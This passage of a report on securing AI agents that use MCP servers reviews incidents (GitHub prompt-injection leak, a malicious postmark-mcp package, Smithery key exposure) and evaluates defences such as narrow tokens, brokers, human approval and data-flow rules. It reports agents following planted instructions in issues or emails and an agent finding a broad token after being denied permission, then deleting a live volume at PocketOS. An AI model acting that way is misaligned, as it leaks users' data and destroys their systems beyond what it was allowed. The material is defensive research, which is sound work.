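Imitations of MCP servers continued to appear in 2026. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package with a name close to that of the official Postgres server. As soon as someone installed it, the package sent out details of the user's machine, including its hostname. It relied on the familiar name to attract victims, rather than on a useful early version.

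### What users could have noticed

The three failures in 2025 would have left different signs, and in two of them someone other than the server's operator was best placed to notice.

| Case | Who failed | What was within reach | Where a user could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana | The service, which wrote and ran its own MCP server | Work data from other organisations that used the server | Unfamiliar names in an agent's answer |
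| Smithery | The hosting company | Keys that users sent through the hosted servers | Unusual activity in the logs of the service that issued the key |
| postmark-mcp | The package's author | Messages sent with the plain email tool, and any secrets in them | An unknown recipient in Postmark's logs |

In the Asana failure, an employee of the organisation that received the wrong data might have noticed another company's project, but the organisation that owned the data would have seen nothing. Even the recipient could easily have missed it, because agents often summarise what they fetch. If the user asked how many tasks were overdue, another company's tasks would have made the number too high.

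A Smithery user could have checked for requests they didn't make or for an unexpected bill. These checks work less well if the attacker uses the key from the hosted server itself, because the attacker's requests then come from the same address as the user's own. If a service records only the key and the address, its records might not show which requests were the attacker's.

The email copies that postmark-mcp sent were the easiest to find, but only outside the conversation. Koi and Postmark both advise users to check their email logs. The agent's record of tool calls would not have shown the copies, since it contained only the request that the user had approved.

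Each failure also calls for a different response. Revoking tokens would not have helped in Asana's case, because no token had leaked. Users of Smithery's hosted servers would have needed to revoke the keys they had sent through those servers. Users of postmark-mcp have to uninstall it first, because it will keep copying their email even if they give it a new Postmark token. They should then replace any passwords or keys that the copied messages contained.

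## Proposals for limiting what a tool can do

Guidance and research on agents that act through a user's account repeatedly propose six measures: narrower and shorter-lived credentials, fewer tools, a broker that keeps the credential away from the agent, a separate identity for the agent, human approval of individual actions, and rules on where data may go. These measures act at different points between the agent and the account, so one that would have kept the salary off GitHub may not stop an email package from secretly adding a recipient.

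### The NSA's guidance of May 2026

The NSA gives specific advice on access control and logs, but mostly describes problems with token lifetime and approval.

On access control, it advises organisations to group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. Tools for public data, such as weather reports, can share one zone, while tools for health or financial records belong in a separate zone with controlled access. It recommends a local server for private data. It also recommends sandboxes, which confine a program to the files and networks it needs, and a filter that lets programs connect only to approved outside addresses. Zones work less well for a server like GitHub's, where the same tool can read both public and private repositories.

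The agency wants logs to record every tool call, with its exact inputs and the identities involved. Where feasible, the log should also include a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that can be used later to check whether anyone has altered the result. Inputs can contain private data, so the log needs protection too.

The NSA's guidance sets no maximum lifetime for tokens. It recommends that MCP messages carry an expiry time and a signature, so that nobody can record a message and send it again later. These measures protect the messages, but a stolen token could still work for a year. The NSA also observes that some implementations have no way to build user approval into the system, but it doesn't specify which actions should need approval.

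The NSA also quotes MCP's documentation on its security principles: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The agency says the protocol also can't verify that a connection is encrypted or that a message is unaltered, and that it gives clients and servers no way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. Limits on a tool therefore have to come from the token, the client or server, or something placed between them.

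### Narrower and shorter-lived credentials

Suppose the developer with one public and twelve private repositories asks an agent to "summarise this week's open issues" in one of the private ones. The agent has to read issues there, but it doesn't need to write anything on GitHub because the summary appears in the chat.

| | What the task needs | Narrowest fine-grained token | Classic token with the "repo" scope |
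|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | One | That one, plus everything public on GitHub | All thirteen, plus everything public on GitHub |
| Content | Issues | Issues | Issues, pull requests and code |
| Which issues | Open ones from this week | All of them | All of them |
| Operations | Reading | Reading | Reading and writing |
| Time | A minute or two | Until the expiry date | Until the expiry date, if there is one |

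With the classic token, the agent could also rewrite the code in all thirteen repositories, merge pull requests and close every issue. The fine-grained token grants much less unneeded access, but it still covers old and closed issues, because GitHub has no permission that limits access to this week's issues. If one of the issues contains planted instructions, an agent with the fine-grained token couldn't change the code, but it could produce a misleading summary or use another server's tool to leak other issues from that repository.

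A short token lifetime mainly helps against theft. It does little when an agent makes a mistake or follows planted instructions during a task, because the token is valid at that moment and the damage can take only seconds (the PocketOS deletion took nine).

A service can also tie a token to a private key, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. In DPoP, one such method, the client signs every request with the key, and the service rejects the token if the signature is missing or wrong. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes eight checks of such a system, which handled them all correctly, including the use of a stolen token without its key. The checks show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't cover a thief who copies the key along with the token. DPoP also wouldn't stop a deceived agent, because the agent's requests would carry a valid signature.

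To use narrow tokens, somebody has to predict what the agent will need, and the service has to offer a token that fits. A narrow token also offers little protection if the agent can find a broad one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another way to finish a task after someone denies them permission. This is often useful, but it can lead the agent to a broad token, as happened at PocketOS.

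### Fewer tools

A user can also leave out tools that the agent doesn't need. This has little downside, and some evidence suggests that agents don't reliably choose the safest tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

An attacker may need the same tool that the task needs. For example, an agent that has to email Alice can use the same tool to email a stranger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence in which a language model chose the necessary tools before each task and removed the rest. This defence let more attacks through than the paper's own system and also made the agent less useful. The paper attributes this to the defence ignoring a tool's inputs, which means it can only allow or block the tool entirely.

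Common software for building agents has a similar gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several frameworks. They restricted which tools an agent could use but didn't check by default whether each call was authorised.

### Permissions fitted to the task

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, checks every tool call against rules for the current task. A rule can cover inputs as well as tools, for instance by permitting messages to only one person. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from a particular address:

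1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. They permit a search for that one email and nothing else.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The model proposes new rules for reading emails and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. The new ones permit more, so they need approval before they take effect.
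4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits the posting rule to that name. The solver confirms that this only removes permissions, so Progent applies it without asking.
5. One of the recent emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if they deceive the model into proposing a rule for this, the solver recognises it as an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse it.

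The solver can determine that a rule permits more, but not whether the user wants the expansion. The to-do list and the planted instructions both arrived by email, and the approver has to accept the expansion for the to-do list and refuse it for the planted instructions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, with a marginal loss for some models.

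The improvement in these headline results came from the rules the model wrote. The tests approved every expansion automatically, so they don't measure the protection from refusing expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a risk that automatic approval leaves open, in which planted text causes an update that loosens the rules. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

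How much Progent helps also depends on the model. The main tests used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% with no defence to 0.5%. The relative reduction is still large, but there were far fewer successful attacks to prevent than with GPT-4o.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use OAuth scopes instead of writing new rules. Their system lists the operations that each scope permits and treats a scope that permits more of them as more sensitive. The agent submits a plan, and the system looks for the least sensitive set of scopes that covers it. In simplified form:

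minimise the total sensitivity of the chosen scopes, so that at least one chosen scope permits each planned operation

If the user hasn't already granted these scopes, MiniScope asks for them. It can only choose from the scopes the service offers, which may be broader than the task needs. To summarise issues in a private repository with GitHub's classic scopes, for example, it would select "repo", which also permits rewriting the code. A task may also have several minimal sets of scopes, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out, so the choice can depend on how the system scores sensitivity.

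Zhu and colleagues measured how small the permissions were but did not measure how many attacks succeeded. On requests that a language model invented for ten real applications, leading commercial models found the minimal permissions only 70% to 83% of the time when asked to choose them directly. The researchers also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. Its advertised features only read emails, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete them.

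Scopes can't express some tasks exactly. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. With OAuth, the user has to permit transfers in general. Under PAuth, the paper's proposal, Chase's server receives the user's request and uses a language model to work out which payment to expect. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user about a payment of $101 or a payment to anyone else.

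In the researchers' tests, PAuth permitted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls that they had altered. But the researchers built the test set themselves and assumed that every request was unambiguous. A server can't tell which calls to expect from a request like "Carry out the to-do list in this email", so PAuth would probably have to ask the user about many of them. Each service would also have to adopt the system and run a language model.

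In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) used 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments and kept 100 of them for testing. A small language model predicted which of 15 permissions each task needed. Compared with granting every permission, limits for each department removed 27.9% of the unnecessary exposure, weighted by risk. Adding the task predictions raised the figure to 84.4%.

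However, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% figure includes those mistaken removals as reductions in risk. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the predictions, 11% of tasks lost a needed permission, but 42% received one they didn't need, compared with 23% for the smaller model. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set beforehand, that fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission.

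Making the model stricter or more generous with permissions may not solve this. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models both left out permissions a task needed and granted others it didn't use. These systems are also hard to compare because they were tested on different tasks and for different outcomes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the field has no agreed criteria and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

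### A broker that adds the credential

MiniScope also keeps the user's credentials from the agent. The agent sends its calls to a separate program, called a broker, which stores the credentials, checks each call and adds the right credential if the user has granted permission. A gateway that all tool calls pass through can do the same job. The remote server IssueDesk similarly stores the GitHub token, and the agent never sees it.

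A broker prevents the agent from leaking the credential or using it to send requests of its own. But a broker without further rules doesn't prevent deception, because it also adds the credential to planted requests. Zhu and colleagues found that MiniScope's calculations and checks added only 1% to 6% to the time a task took.

The broker is also one more program to run and protect. If it stores credentials for many people, a break-in can expose them all, as with the hosted servers at Smithery. The NSA describes security proxies made for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises caution when using them with sensitive data.

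An agent can also bypass the broker. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent, when it runs as a proxy in front of MCP servers, can't control tools built into the agent. A coding agent that finds a token in a file can bypass the proxy too. The filter on outgoing connections that the NSA recommends could prevent this, for instance by letting the agent's machine reach Railway only through the broker.

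### An identity for the agent

When an agent uses a person's token, the service usually records its actions as that person's. An organisation can instead give the agent its own account. Okta, which sells identity management, argues in *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* that every agent needs a unique identity, separate from the accounts of people and other software, as the basis for access decisions and logs. With a separate account, an investigator can tell the agent's actions from the user's, and an administrator can shut off the agent without locking anyone else out. The account can also start with no permissions.

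A separate identity doesn't limit anything if its permissions are broad, as with the service role in the Supabase case. If several employees share one agent account, the agent can also become a confused deputy, because someone may be able to ask it for files that they aren't allowed to open themselves.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to an agent's persistent identity. An organisation can also give each agent its own account to record which agent acted, and use temporary permissions to limit what it can do. It then has more accounts to create, review and eventually delete. The case for separate accounts rests more on general experience with access control than on tests with agents.

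### Human approval and approval fatigue

Approval prompts work only if people notice the requests they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this by having 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

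Participants who had to approve every action blocked the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time. Their choices depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let the assistant read recent bank transactions, and 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

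A second group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide most cases one at a time. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that reviewed every action. For a third group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested activity with far fewer prompts.

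The study shows that people often approve actions nobody asked for, but it does not show that they approve more as they get tired. The session took about 11 minutes, and no real money or accounts were at stake. Most of the unrequested actions were also plausibly helpful, and an attack might have looked either more or less suspicious.

The evidence for approval fatigue comes mostly from what users report. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time, sometimes because of deadlines. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, actions had been approved automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, prompts didn't explain what the command would do. These reports don't show what share of all users turn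 prompts off. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates the effect of fatigue, but it assumes how strong that effect is, and the ranking of approval policies changes with that assumption.

Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain that information. A request to add a paragraph to a README looks harmless unless the user knows that the paragraph came from a private repository. In the postmark-mcp case, the server changed the email after the user had approved it.

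Fewer prompts could leave more attention for the important ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, because the agent can act freely inside it. That works only if the sandbox's boundaries are correct. *Approve What, Exactly?* ties each approval to the exact effect of an action. In its tests with simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task.

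According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to repeated permission prompts in commercial agents is often a language model that reviews actions automatically, and users may have little or no control over that model.

### Rules on where data may flow

A data-flow rule allows an agent to read private data and to publish, but not to publish the private data it has read. One way to enforce this is for someone to label each piece of data and for the system to track it through everything the agent writes, which is precise but difficult.

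In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) puts the labels on tools instead. The system, SAMOS, is a gateway between the host and its MCP servers. A developer or administrator gives each tool two "high" or "low" labels, one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for the places it writes to. The gateway also keeps a label for the whole session and updates it after each call.

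In the GitHub attack, the agent first reads issues in a public repository, so SAMOS labels the session "low". The planted issue contains an instruction to read a private repository, which counts as "high". When the agent tries to do so, the gateway blocks the read, so the private text never reaches the model.

This also blocks legitimate work. A developer might ask the agent to read a public bug report and look for the cause in private code, which involves the same sequence of calls. The user can start the session as "high" instead, but to prevent a leak the gateway would then have to stop the agent from posting its answer in the public repository. Ntousakis suggests using a separate agent and session when confidential work requires public information.

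The labels also have to match what the tool does. GitHub's tool for reading files works on both public and private repositories, so one label for the tool will sometimes be wrong. Ntousakis proposes either changing the tool so that it reports the label of each repository it reads, or splitting it in two. SAMOS also has only two levels, so it can't separate one kind of private data from another, such as salaries from customer records.

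Ntousakis evaluated SAMOS only on the GitHub attack and concluded that it stops the attack while preserving the server's original functionality. The evaluation didn't include a set of ordinary tasks, so it can't show how often the gateway blocks actions it should allow. SAMOS also assumes that tools behave honestly, so it wouldn't have caught postmark-mcp.

Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one GitHub repository per session, a rule that needs no labels. Its software compares the owner and repository name in each GitHub call with those in earlier calls from the same session, and stops the agent if it tries to use a second repository. This would have stopped Invariant's own demonstration as soon as the agent tried to use a private repository after the public one.

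The rule also blocks tasks that leak nothing, such as comparing two public projects or fixing a bug that affects two private repositories with the same owners. It can also miss leaks, because an agent could read one private repository and email the contents out without using a second repository. Invariant criticises ordinary tokens for rigidly restricting what an agent can do, but its own rule is rigid too, and Invariant gives no figures for how much ordinary work the rule prevents.

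### The case for broad access

People use agents partly because they don't know in advance what a task will involve. A developer who asks why a customer's order failed may not know whether the answer is in the code, the logs or the database. In Progent's example, the agent couldn't have known that it would need Slack until it opened the email. A token that covers only the foreseeable steps will sometimes block useful work, judging by Noyan's 21% figure.

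Someone also has to respond each time a limit blocks an action. A user who has to create a new token three times in one afternoon may create a broad one and keep it. If the system asks for permission instead, the user may stop reading the prompts. A looser limit that people keep protects them more than a strict one they switch off after a week. Broad access may be sensible from the start for a project with invented data, a separate backup and no important credentials within reach.

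The argument is stronger for reading than for irreversible actions. An agent may often need to open an unexpected file, but it will rarely have an unexpected need to delete a production database, and waiting for a person to approve it in that case does little harm. Shi and colleagues made a similar distinction in their AgentDojo tests by allowing non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. Broad read access is still risky if the agent can also publish, as the GitHub leak showed.

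When the agent gets access also matters. Someone who needs to merge code on Thursday can wait until then to give the agent that permission. Progent's low share of expansions suggests that an agent can start with few permissions and seldom have to ask for more. That result comes from simulated tasks, though, and real work may be less predictable.

### The measures against the six cases

Each entry in the table describes the effect of one measure on its own, if someone had set it up well before the incident. "Broker" means a program that only stores and adds credentials, without rules about data flow. "Would reduce" means that the measure would lessen the damage or make the failure less likely.

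| Measure | GitHub | Supabase | PocketOS | Asana | Smithery | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower, shorter-lived credentials | Would stop: no access to private repositories | Would stop: no access to the table of tokens | Would stop: token could change only domains | Would reduce: fewer kinds of data could leak | Would reduce: stolen keys permit less and expire sooner | No effect: the copy needs only permission to send |
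| Fewer tools | Would stop: no tool that can publish | No effect: the task needs the SQL tool | No effect: agent didn't use an MCP tool | Would reduce: fewer kinds of data could leak | No effect: flaw was in the hosting platform | No effect: the task needs the email tool |
| Broker | No effect: it adds the token to the planted request too | No effect: it adds the key to the planted query too | Would stop: no token in a file for the agent to find | No effect: Asana's own server mixed up the data | No effect: hosted server still receives the key | No effect: server adds the recipient later |
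| Agent's own identity | Would stop: account has access only to the public repository | Would stop: account can read only tickets | No effect: the owner's token is still in the file | Would reduce: account can see fewer kinds of data | Would reduce: stolen key opens only the agent's account | No effect: agent's account sends the copy |
| Human approval | Would reduce: user may notice the private repository | Would reduce: developer may notice the query for tokens | Would reduce: user may recognise the live volume | No effect: the request was legitimate | No effect: theft happens outside the conversation | No effect: server changes the email after approval |
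| Data-flow rules | Would stop: private text can't reach the public repository | Would stop: tokens can't reach the ticket, if labels cover tables | No effect: the harm was deletion, not a leak | No effect: data came through a permitted call | No effect: keys leak from the host's machines | No effect: copy leaves from Postmark's machines |
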